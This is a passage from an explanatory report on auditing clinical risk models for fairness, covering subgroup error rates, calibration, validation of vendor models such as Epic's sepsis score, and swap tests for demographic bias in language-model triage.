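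The main exception was a demographic parity penalty, which raised the readmission model's AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. This improvement may be due to chance, because the researchers tested the models on a tenth of the patients, which would include only about 45 Black patients who were readmitted. They also note that their penalties may exaggerate the trade-off between equality and accuracy, since training methods that impose equality as a strict constraint might lose less accuracy.

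A drop in AUROC does not show how much patients lose. In their 2022 study of heart disease, Pfohl and colleagues measured that loss in terms of net benefit. They assumed that doctors would prescribe statins to patients whose ten-year risk exceeded either 7.5% or 20%, and that statins would cut everyone's risk by 27.5%.

Without a penalty, sensitivity and the false positive rate were both highest for Black patients and lowest for Asian patients, in line with how common heart disease was in each group. Equalising the rates therefore removed the sensitivity advantage of the group with the most disease.

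The original model somewhat overestimated risk in every group. A light equalised odds penalty corrected part of this, so net benefit barely changed and may even have risen at the 20% threshold. A strong penalty reduced net benefit in every group because it pushed all the predictions towards the average risk. At its limit, the penalty would give every patient in the invented groups a predicted risk of 15.5%. Error rates would then be equal at any threshold, but at 20% the model would flag nobody.

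Most of the lost benefit came from this distortion of the risks, and less from poorer ranking. The researchers could recover most of the lost benefit by adjusting the thresholds to the patients' real risks, but the error rates then differed between groups at least as much as without the penalty. They also tried training methods, including GroupDRO, meant to improve performance for the worst-off group. None raised the AUROC for any group, and most lowered it substantially, though some improved calibration.

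These results are good evidence against using equalised odds penalties to decide who gets statins. They are weaker evidence about other decisions, because statins are cheap and patients don't have to compete for them. The results also hold only if the claims data recorded heart disease equally well in every group. A hospital could probably get the same result as the light penalty by recalibrating the original model.

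### How to read a gap between groups

If a good model can have unequal error rates, a hospital that finds a gap needs a way to tell whether anything is wrong. The 2025 paper by Pfohl and colleagues recommends matched comparisons. The auditor weights each patient in the whole population so that the weighted population resembles the group being audited in one respect, such as predicted risk. The auditor then measures the model's performance in the weighted population and subtracts it from the performance in the group. The meaning of any remaining difference depends on what the auditor matched.

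| Matched on | What a remaining gap suggests |
|---|---|
| Predicted risk | The same score means a different risk in this group |
| Inputs | Group membership carries information about the outcome that the inputs lack |
| Outcome | People with the same outcome get different scores in this group |

The second row applies to models that do not use group membership. Matching on predicted risk removes the gap in sensitivity between A and B, but it would do so even if the model left out a useful input or cases were missing from the record. The auditor therefore still has to examine the inputs and the label.

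The researchers tried the method on simulated data and on an American census survey. They used the survey to build one model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and another that predicted whether they had public health insurance. For income, the inputs explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups, and adding race improved the predictions only slightly. For insurance, the inputs generally did not explain the differences, and adding race improved the predictions for nearly every group. Neither model predicted a health outcome, and hospital records have problems that a census survey lacks, such as tests that doctors order only for some patients.

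In the simulations, when group membership carried useful information, adding it to the model improved the risk estimates and net benefit. Sensitivity did not always improve, because it often rose or fell with the number of healthy patients flagged. A hospital that compared the models with and without group membership by sensitivity alone could have rejected the better one.

### What the 2026 review recommends

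A review of fairness measures by Matos and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in May 2026, found that researchers rarely measure benefit. The reviewers screened 820 records published between 2014 and 2024 and included 42 studies containing 63 measures. Only 19 of the measures were designed for health care. Only one, subgroup net benefit, measured clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on the model do more good than harm.

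The reviewers sorted the measures by whether they use the recorded outcome. Forty-eight do, including differences in sensitivity, calibration and AUROC. The other 15 compare only the predictions, such as the share of patients flagged in each group. Matos and colleagues advise using outcome-based measures when the recorded outcome reliably shows who is ill, and considering prediction-only measures when it does not. For example, a biopsy is a reliable test for prostate cancer, so an auditor can reasonably judge a model's errors against biopsy results. Even then, Matos and colleagues suggest checking whether known risk factors explain any difference between groups in the share of patients flagged.

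They then judged each measure, and the table gives their advice on the main ones. *Negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged patients who do not have the outcome.

| Measure compared between groups | Advice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended if the model informs a clear clinical decision | It weighs benefits against harms |
| AUROC | Recommended alongside calibration | It measures only ranking |
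| Share flagged among patients with the same legitimate risk factors | Recommended if those factors work alike in every group | It allows for real differences in need |
| Calibration | Caution | A single figure can hide the direction of the error, so each group needs a plot |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate | Caution; report both | The threshold may be arbitrary, and either figure alone can mislead |
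| Positive and negative predictive value | Caution; report both | The same |
| Sensitivity in the worst-off group | Caution | A small group can do badly by chance, and the measure may encourage levelling down |
| Equalised odds as one figure | Advised against | It is unclear how to combine two kinds of error |
| Overall accuracy | Advised against | A flawed model can score higher than a good one |
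| Area under the precision–recall curve | Advised against | It favours groups with more cases |

Group B illustrates the objection to accuracy. The invented model classifies 83% of the group's patients correctly, while a model that flagged nobody would classify 89% correctly. The precision–recall curve plots positive predictive value against sensitivity, and positive predictive value tends to be higher where the outcome is more common.

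The advice against equalised odds applies only to reporting and does not address the moral argument for equal error rates. A combined equalised odds figure of 20 percentage points could mean that a group has more missed cases, more false alarms or both, and these call for different responses. If a hospital reports sensitivity and the false positive rate separately, readers can still check equalised odds themselves.

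Calibration arguably deserves a stronger recommendation than to be used with caution. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* treats it as a fairness principle in its own right, because it ensures that a given score means the same risk in every group. Matos and colleagues agree that equal calibration is desirable in principle, but they have reservations about single-number summaries of it, which depend on how the auditor divides patients into bands and can treat overestimates and underestimates alike.

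Their example of the care-management algorithm is less convincing. They suggest that a measure that ignores the recorded outcome might have exposed the algorithm's bias earlier, but the simplest such measure, the share of each group flagged, would have made the algorithm appear to favour Black patients. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the enrolment cutoff, so the algorithm flagged a larger share of Black patients than of White patients. An auditor can see the bias only by comparing equally ill patients, as in the third row of the table, which requires a measure of illness other than cost.

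The share flagged is hard to interpret in other studies too. Matos and colleagues describe one in which models predicted which of nearly 40,000 glaucoma patients would need surgery within a year. The difference between the sexes in the share flagged was 0.134 when the models left out sensitive attributes and 0.038 when they included them. Removing an attribute therefore does not necessarily make the flags more equal, but these figures do not show which model flagged the right patients.

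Ratios can also obscure how well a model performs. An evaluation of a deterioration score from Epic, a large supplier of record software, divided the AUROC in each group by that in a reference group. The ratio was above 1 for most groups and 0.93 for patients of unknown ethnicity. A ratio near 1 means only that the model ranks patients about equally well in both groups, and it could rank them badly in both.

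The reviewers based their recommendations on their own judgement and did not test the measures on data. They write that subgroup net benefit needs more evaluation. They also think it is not enough that every group gains from a model, because a group that gains less may be the first to lose out as the model ages. They cite a study of American veterans in which a model for pneumonia after surgery became less accurate over about ten years, and its accuracy fell more for Black patients.

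### Ranking within a group and against everyone

Even the AUROC, which the review recommends, can miss a problem when patients from different groups compete for the same places. It is usually calculated separately in each group, so it shows how well the model ranks women against other women, for example, but not against men. The table shows how often the invented model correctly ranks pairs of patients from the same group and pairs from different groups.

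| Patient with the outcome | Patient without it | Pairs ranked correctly (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 73% |
| B | B | 75% |
| A | B | 86% |
| B | A | 62% |

If the hospital put everyone in one queue, patients from B who will have the outcome would often wait behind patients from A who will not. The separate AUROCs for A and B do not show this problem.

With many groups, such a table gets long. Five groups need 25 figures. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, propose one figure per group instead. Their group-level AUROC counts every pair in which at least one of the two patients belongs to the group:

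group-level AUROC for A = P(the patient with the outcome scores higher, given that either patient is in A)

The Duke University researchers did the same for the *concordance index*, a version of the AUROC that accounts for time. It is the chance that, of two people, the one who has the event sooner has the higher predicted risk.

Researchers tested PREVENT, a set of heart-risk equations that don't use race, on the electronic records of 166,088 Americans, 2,934 of whom had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. PREVENT ranked people by risk about equally well within each racial and ethnic group, but the group-level measures showed larger differences.

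| Group | Concordance index within group | Group-level index | AUROC within group | Group-level AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Hispanic | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |

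In the group-level columns, PREVENT does best for Asian and Hispanic people and worst for people with public insurance by the concordance index, but the order is reversed by the AUROC. Wang and colleagues do not explain this. One reason may be that the measures handle incomplete follow-up differently. PREVENT predicts risk over ten years, but the records covered an average of 7.1 years. The AUROC counts anyone without a recorded event as healthy, however soon their records end. The concordance index uses a pair of people only if one had an event while the other was still under observation.

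The group-level measure also has a more basic limitation. In the invented example, it is 0.76 for A and 0.77 for B, which hides the imbalance between 86% and 62%, because each group's figure includes both kinds of pair and the good result offsets the bad one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores which of the two patients comes from the group, and regard this as a simplification, but that direction is what matters to a hospital deciding who gets a scarce place.

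An imbalance between groups also does not prove that the model is at fault, since the invented model has one and still estimates every recorded risk correctly. Public insurance in the United States covers most people over 65, so part of the PREVENT result may reflect age. The study makes a good case for looking at ranking between groups, but its summary figure is not yet reliable enough to show which group a model serves worst. With two or three groups, there are few enough pairs to report them all.

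### Which measures to report

Choosing measures, like choosing a label, should start with what happens to a flagged patient. Whatever the decision, a hospital should publish each group's figures, with their uncertainty, and the differences between groups. It should name the threshold and explain the balance of harms behind it. It should also compare the model's net benefit in each group with that of flagging everyone or nobody in that group.

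| Decision | Measures to report for each group | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a treatment to everyone above a set risk, such as statins | Calibration near the threshold; net benefit | People treated too early or too late for their real risk |
| Urgent alerts, such as for sepsis | Sensitivity and false positive rate; net benefit at the chosen threshold | Missed cases, and what it would cost to find more |
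| Allocating scarce places, such as in care management | Illness among people with the same score; share selected among equally ill people; ranking between groups in both directions | People passed over for others who need the place less |
| Flags that lead to an invasive test, such as a biopsy | Positive and negative predictive value; calibration; net benefit | Unnecessary procedures and false reassurance |
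| Telling patients their risk, with no fixed threshold | A calibration plot; AUROC | Risks that are too high or too low, and poor ranking |
| Any decision for which the record may miss cases | The measures above, recalculated with a more reliable outcome or with tests on a random sample; share flagged among people with the same risk factors | Illness that an audit against the record cannot detect |

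## What validation evidence is needed before a model is used

A hospital can take these measures from the model's supplier or calculate them from its own records. A supplier may publish a table of performance by race, sex and age, using data from the hospitals where it developed and tested the model. People disagree about whether a hospital that buys the model can rely on that table or must also test the model on its own patients.

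The supplier's one real advantage is that it can pool records from many hospitals and so measure performance in groups too small for any one hospital to study. But error rates depend on the patients as well as the model. For example, the invented model's sensitivity in group B would rise from 63.6% to 87.5% at a hospital where half of group B was in the high band. A supplier that tested its model there could correctly report 87.5%, but that figure would be wrong for the first hospital.

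### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model, which many American hospitals use, is the best-known case in which a supplier's figures have been compared with outside tests. The first version was a logistic regression that estimated the risk of sepsis from demographic details, laboratory results, medicines and other data. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies, with a total cohort of 922,754, and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients in which the model, at standard thresholds, identified 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

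The pooled figure also hides large differences between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the first version produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital could therefore match the supplier's figure, but it could not know in advance whether it would. Epic's model for unplanned readmissions came much closer to its reported performance, with a pooled AUROC of 0.70 compared with the 0.73 that Epic had reported from one site.

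Epic has since released a second version of the sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large American health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, a clear improvement. But performance still varied widely between institutions, and the model produced a great many alerts, most of them false. The study recommends that every hospital using the model validate it locally.

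A hospital that compares its own results with a supplier's also has to check that both used the same counting method. A sepsis model, for example, recalculates each patient's risk many times during a stay. Researchers often judge it by each patient's highest score, which can overstate its performance. If the score first crosses the threshold after doctors have started antibiotics, the patient still counts as a correct detection, although the alert came too late to help. This method can also distort comparisons between groups, because longer stays give patients' scores more chances to cross the threshold. A group that stays longer will tend to have both higher sensitivity and more false alarms.

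All these figures are for patients as a whole. A model whose overall accuracy changes this much from one hospital to the next is unlikely to have stable error rates in each group.

### How often researchers test for fairness

Published research offers hospitals little help with this. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree et al., 2025) reviewed 45 influential papers, 23 on models for cardiovascular disease and 22 on models for COVID-19. None used a fairness measure such as equalised odds or equal opportunity. Comparing AUROCs by sex or race was "somewhat common", but the papers rarely discussed what the differences meant for fairness.

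Many of the researchers had too little data to test much for differences between racial or ethnic groups. Only 14 of the cardiovascular papers had data on race or ethnicity, and in 13 of those, more than half of the participants came from one group. One study used over nine million patient records, but over 85% of the patients were White or had no recorded ethnicity. Three of the COVID-19 papers cited a shortage of diverse data as the reason for leaving race out.

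Rountree and colleagues searched Google Scholar in November 2023 and reviewed only highly cited papers on two diseases. Their review is therefore weak evidence about the commercial models that hospitals buy, and it cannot show whether practice has improved since.

### An audit at Stanford

Stanford's health system audited two models that predict death within about a year, to decide whether clinicians should use them to choose patients for advance care planning, a conversation about the care a patient wants near the end of life. The models were Epic's End-of-Life Index, which has 46 inputs, and Stanford's own model, which has 13,189 inputs and was already in use in general hospital medicine. The auditors tested both models in general hospital medicine and on cancer wards, and also tested Epic's index in primary care.

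To avoid waiting a year or more for deaths to occur, the auditors asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within one year, or within two years in primary care, and used the answer "no" as the outcome in place of death. They sent the question through the record system and offered chocolates as an incentive. Clinicians answered for 344 of 386 patients in primary care and 413 of 545 in hospital medicine, and two cancer doctors on the audit team supplied another 225 answers.

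The last column of the table divides the number of patients clinicians expected to die by the number of deaths the model predicted. A perfectly calibrated model would score 1.

| Setting and model | Patients | Flagged | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Expected by clinicians ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, Epic | 338 | 9% | 37% | 83% | 4.1 |
| Cancer wards, Epic | 150 | 21% | 27% | 88% | 3.0 |
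| Cancer wards, Stanford | 114 | 75% | 89% | 82% | 1.7 |
| Hospital medicine, Epic | 305 | 11% | 20% | 76% | 2.5 |
| Hospital medicine, Stanford | 225 | 38% | 69% | 80% | 1.5 |

Epic's index was usually right about the patients it flagged, but it missed most of those clinicians were worried about. Stanford's model found far more of them, but the comparison is biased in its favour because clinicians could see its flags when they answered, and one of the cancer doctors sometimes consulted them.

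Neither model performed differently for women and men. The clearest gap was on the cancer wards, among Hispanic patients whose race was recorded as "other". Clinicians expected 22 of these patients to die within a year, and Epic's index flagged two of them (9%, against 27% for all patients). It flagged none of the 13 men. Either the model underestimated these patients' risk or the clinicians overestimated it. The auditors thought the first more likely, because clinicians' answers on those wards did not differ markedly between ethnic groups. But the label is weak, since the surprise question identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who went on to die in 16 earlier studies.

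The audit took an average of 115 hours of staff time per setting across the three settings. Processing and analysing the data took 48 of these hours, and the clinicians' answers took only nine. The auditors estimated that they could repeat the audit in 75 hours. The work was spread over eight to ten months because it needed data from several departments and competed with everyone's other duties.

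Poor data were a bigger obstacle than the hours the audit took. In the two hospital settings, the auditors lost about a quarter of the clinicians' answers when linking them to Epic's scores and patients' demographic details, and nearly half when linking them to Stanford's scores. They also suspected that many race and ethnicity entries were wrong, because earlier checks at a Stanford clinic had found that these often differed from patients' own descriptions. All ten decision makers surveyed said that results by group would affect whether they used a model, and eight named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits.

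### How many patients a subgroup test needs

The Stanford auditors calculated how many patients they needed only for measuring overall calibration. Testing sensitivity in a group takes far more data, because only patients who had the outcome count towards it. Roy and colleagues note that the number of such patients in the smaller group limits any comparison of sensitivity, however large the whole dataset is.

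Suppose that a hospital has 20,000 records and that a group makes up 1% of them, or 200 patients. If 11% have the outcome, there are 22 cases. If the model flags 14, its measured sensitivity is 64%. A standard formula for the 95% interval around a proportion *p* measured in *n* cases, known as the Wilson interval, is:

(*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*), where *z* = 1.96

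If a model finds 14 of the 22 cases in a group, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 43% to 80%. If it finds 80% of cases among everyone else, the hospital cannot tell whether it works equally well for this group or only about half as well. Reporting "no significant difference" would be accurate but would not resolve that uncertainty.

The table shows how the interval changes with the number of cases. The first row covers a subgroup of the same 200 patients, assuming that half are women and a quarter of the women are over 75.

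| Patients tested | Number | With the outcome | Flagged | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women over 75 in the group | 25 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 21% to 94% |
| The whole group, from 20,000 records | 200 | 22 | 14 | 64% | 43% to 80% |
| The whole group, from 100,000 records | 1,000 | 110 | 70 | 64% | 54% to 72% |
| The whole group, from 1 million records | 10,000 | 1,100 | 700 | 64% | 61% to 66% |

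To measure the model's sensitivity in this group to within ten percentage points, the hospital would need about 89 cases, which would take about 81,000 records. To get within five points, it would need about 320,000 records. The false positive rate is easier to measure because most patients do not have the outcome. If the model flags 26 of the group's 178 patients without the outcome, the interval is 10% to 21%.

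Groups defined by several characteristics at once quickly become small, even in a large dataset. Xu, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Group and Individual Fairness Auditing in Clinical AI*, used the records of 59,047 surgical patients, of whom 166 were Native American. They kept a fifth of the records for testing, which would leave about 33 Native American patients in the test set, and only some of those would have had the outcome.

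The Stanford result therefore looks less certain. When 2 of 22 patients are flagged, the confidence interval is 3% to 28%, which just includes the overall figure of 27%. When none of 13 are flagged, the interval is 0% to 23%, which excludes 27%. But the auditors compared many groups, and some will look bad by chance. If a hospital makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

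Significance tests can also direct attention to the wrong groups, because they can miss a large gap in a small group and flag a modest gap in a large one. Roy and colleagues tested 15 attributes on synthetic patients. The number of significant results for an attribute had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of its gap, and 0.78 with that gap divided by the smallest gap detectable in the data.

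Pooled records from a supplier or several hospitals are the only realistic evidence for small groups, which is the strongest argument for a supplier's table. Hospitals can help by publishing the number of patients and cases behind each percentage, even when the numbers are too small to support a conclusion, so that others can combine them.

### Scotland's emergency admission score

SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next year and covers about 80% of Scotland's population. General practitioners use it to plan care that might prevent an admission. Because the national health service both produces and uses the score, testing it on national records is a form of local validation.

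In *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024) used data on 4.3 million people to test the version of the score in use since 2012. They compared people over 65 with people under 25, women with men, the most deprived fifth with the least deprived, White people with everyone else, urban with rural areas, and the mainland with the islands. They calculated error rates at every cutoff from 1% to 99% and published the results in an interactive atlas.

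The score was well calibrated in essentially every group, but its error rates differed between groups. Thoma and colleagues defined missed cases as the share of people below the cutoff who were admitted or died, and false alarms as the share of people above it who had neither outcome. These rates are the complements of negative and positive predictive value, so they are not comparable with the sensitivities above. Missed cases were more common among older people, in urban areas and on the mainland. False alarms were more common among younger people, the least deprived and people who were not White, and in rural areas and on the islands. Some of these gaps were small, with the urban–rural difference in missed cases at most about one percentage point.

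The researchers then adjusted the comparisons for differences in age, sex and deprivation between the groups. The urban–rural gap in missed cases narrowed, so these differences explained part of it. The gap between the mainland and the islands grew, so the differences had been hiding some of it. The gaps in false alarms hardly changed.

They also examined people with a score below 10% who nevertheless had an emergency admission or died. Accidents, assaults, self-harm and medical complications were especially common causes among men, people under 25 and people in the most deprived areas. Respiratory illness was less common among these missed cases than among all admissions, presumably because the record contains earlier signs of it. Knowing the causes is more useful to a hospital than knowing the error rates alone, because if a group's missed cases are mostly accidents, neither retraining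 the model nor moving the threshold will find many of them.

Thoma and colleagues oppose changing the score to equalise error rates. They argue that the change would make the score worse at predicting admissions, with no obvious benefit to the population's health. Their data support the first claim better than the second, because they did not study how doctors use the scores or whose health improves.

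Even with 4.3 million records, some ethnic minority groups were too small to analyse separately, so the researchers combined all ethnic minorities into one category. Ethnicity was missing for 11.5% of people, who were on average much older than the rest. The atlas also appeared 12 years after this version of the score went into use, so its findings about the score's errors could not inform the decision to adopt it.

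### Auditing pockets of similar patients

Both audits relied on groups that the auditors had chosen beforehand, so they could miss errors that affect other kinds of patient. In November 2026, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* proposed looking for errors in *pockets*, which are sets of patients who are similar in the ways that matter for predicting the outcome. The method works as follows:

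1. Divide the records at random into separate parts, one for finding the pockets and another for testing the model. Keep each hospital's records together.
2. On the first part, train a random forest to predict the outcome. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts patients into small sets through a series of questions about their inputs. Two patients are similar if many trees put them in the same set.
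3. Link each patient to the most similar others, and divide the resulting network into clusters. These are the pockets.
4. Assign the patients in the second part to the pockets, leaving out anyone who does not clearly fit.
5. In each pocket, calculate the average of the predicted minus the observed outcome, for everyone and then for each group.

The auditor does not use race, sex or the model's own errors to form the pockets, so the same pockets can be used to compare several models. A second set of pockets, built with a simpler linear method, catches errors that follow one strong predictor. The confidence intervals account for the number of pockets tested. For outcomes such as death, the auditor tests a pocket only if each group in it has at least 100 patients, with at least ten expected to have the outcome and at least ten expected not to.

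The method's main benefit is that it separates two causes of a gap between groups. Suppose the model is accurate except in one pocket of very ill patients. The table shows two ways that predicted risk minus true risk could be three percentage points lower for group D than for group C.

| | Error in the pocket (C, D) | Share of group in the pocket (C, D) | Overall error (C, D) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
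| Model underestimates risk for every very ill patient | −10, −10 | 20%, 50% | −2, −5 | −3 |
| Model underestimates risk only for D's very ill patients | 0, −10 | 30%, 30% | 0, −3 | −3 |

An ordinary comparison of the groups gives −3 in both cases. In the top row, D has more of the patients for whom the model fails, and correcting its predictions for very ill people would help both groups. In the bottom row, that correction would make the model wrong for C. The developer would instead have to find out what differs between similar patients in C and D, such as a missing input or a label that means different things in the two groups.

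Both causes appeared in data on the care-management algorithm. The auditors used a public synthetic dataset of 48,784 patient-years, generated from the original study's records. They converted the cost-based score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, close to the observed average of 1.36. But the score underestimated illness by 0.78 conditions in a pocket of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions. This pocket contained a third of the patient-years. In the other four pockets, the score overestimated illness by 0.19 to 0.72 conditions.

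The score underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.65 conditions more than White patients'. Part of this gap arose because 49% of Black patient-years were in the high blood pressure pocket, compared with 33% of White patient-years. That difference can account for roughly 0.2 of the 0.65 conditions. Most of the rest was a gap between similar Black and White patients. Within the high blood pressure pocket, the score underestimated illness by 0.61 conditions more in Black patients. The auditors found no significant gap in any pocket for a model trained to predict illness directly.

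They also found that a model trained to predict cost overestimated women's chronic conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which an audit limited to race would have missed. The gap was significant in all five of the main pockets.

The second test concerned APACHE IVa, a score that intensive care units use to predict deaths. The auditors had valid scores for 20,923 stays at 40 American hospitals.

| Patients | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths |
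|---|---|---|
| All | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| Mostly on ventilators | 21.2% | 16.9% |
| Low risk, mostly without a blood gas test | 5.4% | 2.4% |
| Moderate risk | 5.7% | 5.4% |

A hospital that saw only the first row might lower every prediction by about a quarter. The score would then be too low for the moderate-risk patients, whose predictions were already about right. The auditors added this analysis after looking at the data, and the finding for ventilated patients would not pass a stricter test.

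They found no significant gap between Black and White patients, but only two pockets had enough data for the comparison. They could not compare Hispanic and White patients at all, because most of the Hispanic patients came from about four hospitals. The method shows which comparisons lack evidence, but it does not supply that evidence.

In simulations, the auditors planted errors for one group and checked whether the method found them. It located the affected patients better than the best alternative in 15 of 17 scenarios. It did worse when an error was unrelated to anything that predicts the outcome, and it is no better than any other audit at finding cases missing from the record. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* describes a related method that doesn't use pockets and instead repeatedly splits patients where the model's errors differ most.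 In data from a large trial of heart attack treatment, age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure repeatedly distinguished the patients for whom models performed differently.

### Changing the race or sex in a record

Large language models can read the notes in a record and recommend what to do, but they often don't estimate the patient's risk. Without a risk estimate, researchers can't check calibration, so many use a *swap test*, in which they change only the patient's stated race or sex and see whether the recommendation changes.

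Tests that swap a patient's demographic details need careful design. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, changes the patient's sex and name but keeps the complaint, vital signs, history, medicines and allergies the same. It excludes conditions such as pregnancy and prostate disease, for which a swap would make no sense. It also replaces some names with others from the same sex and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. If these name changes alter the answers as often as changing the sex does, the model may be unstable rather than biased. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) uses 12 versions of each case, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial categories, so it can detect effects on groups such as Black women.

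In a swap test published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having high incomes. The study used written cases, and newer models may behave differently. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the researchers planned to pilot models in hospitals.

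Developers also combine several copies of a language model into a team that discusses each case, hoping the copies will correct one another's mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether discussion also removes bias, using 120 real emergency cases and five openly available models. Each team had five copies of one model. The copies first answered separately, then read some or all of the others' answers over two rounds, and a final step produced the team's decision. Testing each model with four patterns of communication gave 20 kinds of team.

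Changing a patient's race from White to Black changed a single model's triage level, on a five-level scale, in 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons. Most of these changes made the Black patient more urgent. Llama, for example, rated the Black patient more urgent in 99 comparisons and less urgent in 11. All 20 kinds of teams of model copies had the same bias, and in 13 of them the average gap was at least as large as when the copies answered separately. The gaps were small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to moving one patient in 20 up by one level.

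The researchers tried several ways to correct the bias. Telling the final step to be fair made almost no difference, and neither did removing every mention of race from its input, because race had already influenced the triage levels that the copies passed on. Telling every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 kinds of team. Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem. In a further experiment, the copies wrote 1,983 explanations in cases where the team's decision differed by race, and none mentioned race.

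Removing race from the case given to every copy of the model eliminated the gap by design, and accuracy stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues prefer to give each copy a different version of the case, so that the copies together in effect compare the versions, because deleting race does not help if other details in a record reveal it. Their approach shrank the gap between copies by 67% to 94% when every copy could read all the others' answers. If a hospital's model does not need race, deleting it is still the obvious first step.

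Passing a swap test is weak evidence of fairness. The test changes only the patient's recorded group, but real patients in different groups may also have had different medical tests, diagnoses and notes, so it cannot detect bias that comes from unequal care. The care-management algorithm would have passed because race was not an input.

Failing a test that swaps patient characteristics does not show that patients would be worse off, because the test does not identify which answer was right. In *Disparity Laundering*, the models' triage was about equally accurate for the Black and White versions of the cases, though the researchers could check only 60 cases. They argue that unneeded urgency still harms patients by exposing them to extra tests and delaying care for others. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an audit that compared swaps with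 patients' outcomes. Swaps involving psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use, age and frequent visits led to harmful changes in priority, but those involving race, language and insurance did not.

Comparing real patients avoids some of these problems. Xu and colleagues matched surgical patients from different groups on clinical details such as age, weight and other illnesses, then compared their predicted risks of delirium. The average difference in predicted risk was 4.5 percentage points larger when they matched White patients with Asian patients than when they matched White patients with one another. But the result depends on which details the researchers use to match patients, and the measure doesn't show which patient had the higher risk.

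### The order of tests

Subgroup validation should come first, using the largest pool of records available. The supplier can do it once on behalf of all its customers, and it may rule out a model before any hospital spends time on it. Language models should also undergo swap tests at this stage. A hospital should then validate the model on its own past records. It can check overall accuracy, calibration, the share of patients flagged and error rates in its larger patient groups. If needed, it can recalibrate the model or change the threshold before anyone relies on it.

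The next step is *silent running*, in which the model scores current patients but staff do not see the results. This tests whether the live data match the records used earlier, for instance whether a laboratory result arrives in time to be used. It is also the last chance to measure errors before the alerts start to change the outcomes. Suppose that staff respond to every flag from the invented model and prevent half of the outcomes that flagged patients would otherwise have had. The model itself has not changed, but its measured performance has:

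| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity during silent running | 87.5% | 63.6% |
| Apparent sensitivity once staff respond | 77.8% | 46.7% |
| Positive predictive value during silent running | 35% | 35% |
| Apparent positive predictive value once staff respond | 17.5% | 17.5% |

The gap in sensitivity appears to grow from 24 to 31 percentage points, even though the alerts have helped patients in both groups. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* corrects for this by estimating what would have happened without treatment. The correction requires data on who was treated and why, and there must be some similar patients who were not treated.

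Silent running cannot last long enough to answer every question. A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would need about four years to measure sensitivity to within ten percentage points in a group that makes up 1% of its patients, and during that time no patients would benefit from the model, even if it was useful. A few months may be enough to find faults in the data and large errors in the main groups.

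Monitoring has to continue after that, because patients, tests and recording habits change. A model can then lose more accuracy in one group than in another, as the veterans' pneumonia model did. The simplest warning sign is a change in the number of alerts, which a hospital can count without waiting for outcomes. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts before and during the COVID-19 pandemic in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Counting alerts separately for each group would also show whether a change affects some groups more than others.

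Detecting a change in error rates is harder. Roy and colleagues tested a monitor that adds up small departures from the usual gap between groups and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. On synthetic data, its false alarms and missed changes depended more on which simulated patients it followed than on the disease. A limit that works at one hospital may therefore fail at another, so each hospital would have to set its own, using records from a period when the model was known to work. Hospitals that use language models should also repeat their swap tests whenever the supplier updates the model, because most audits test a commercial model without fixing its version.

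## Who has to document the evidence, and who gets to see it

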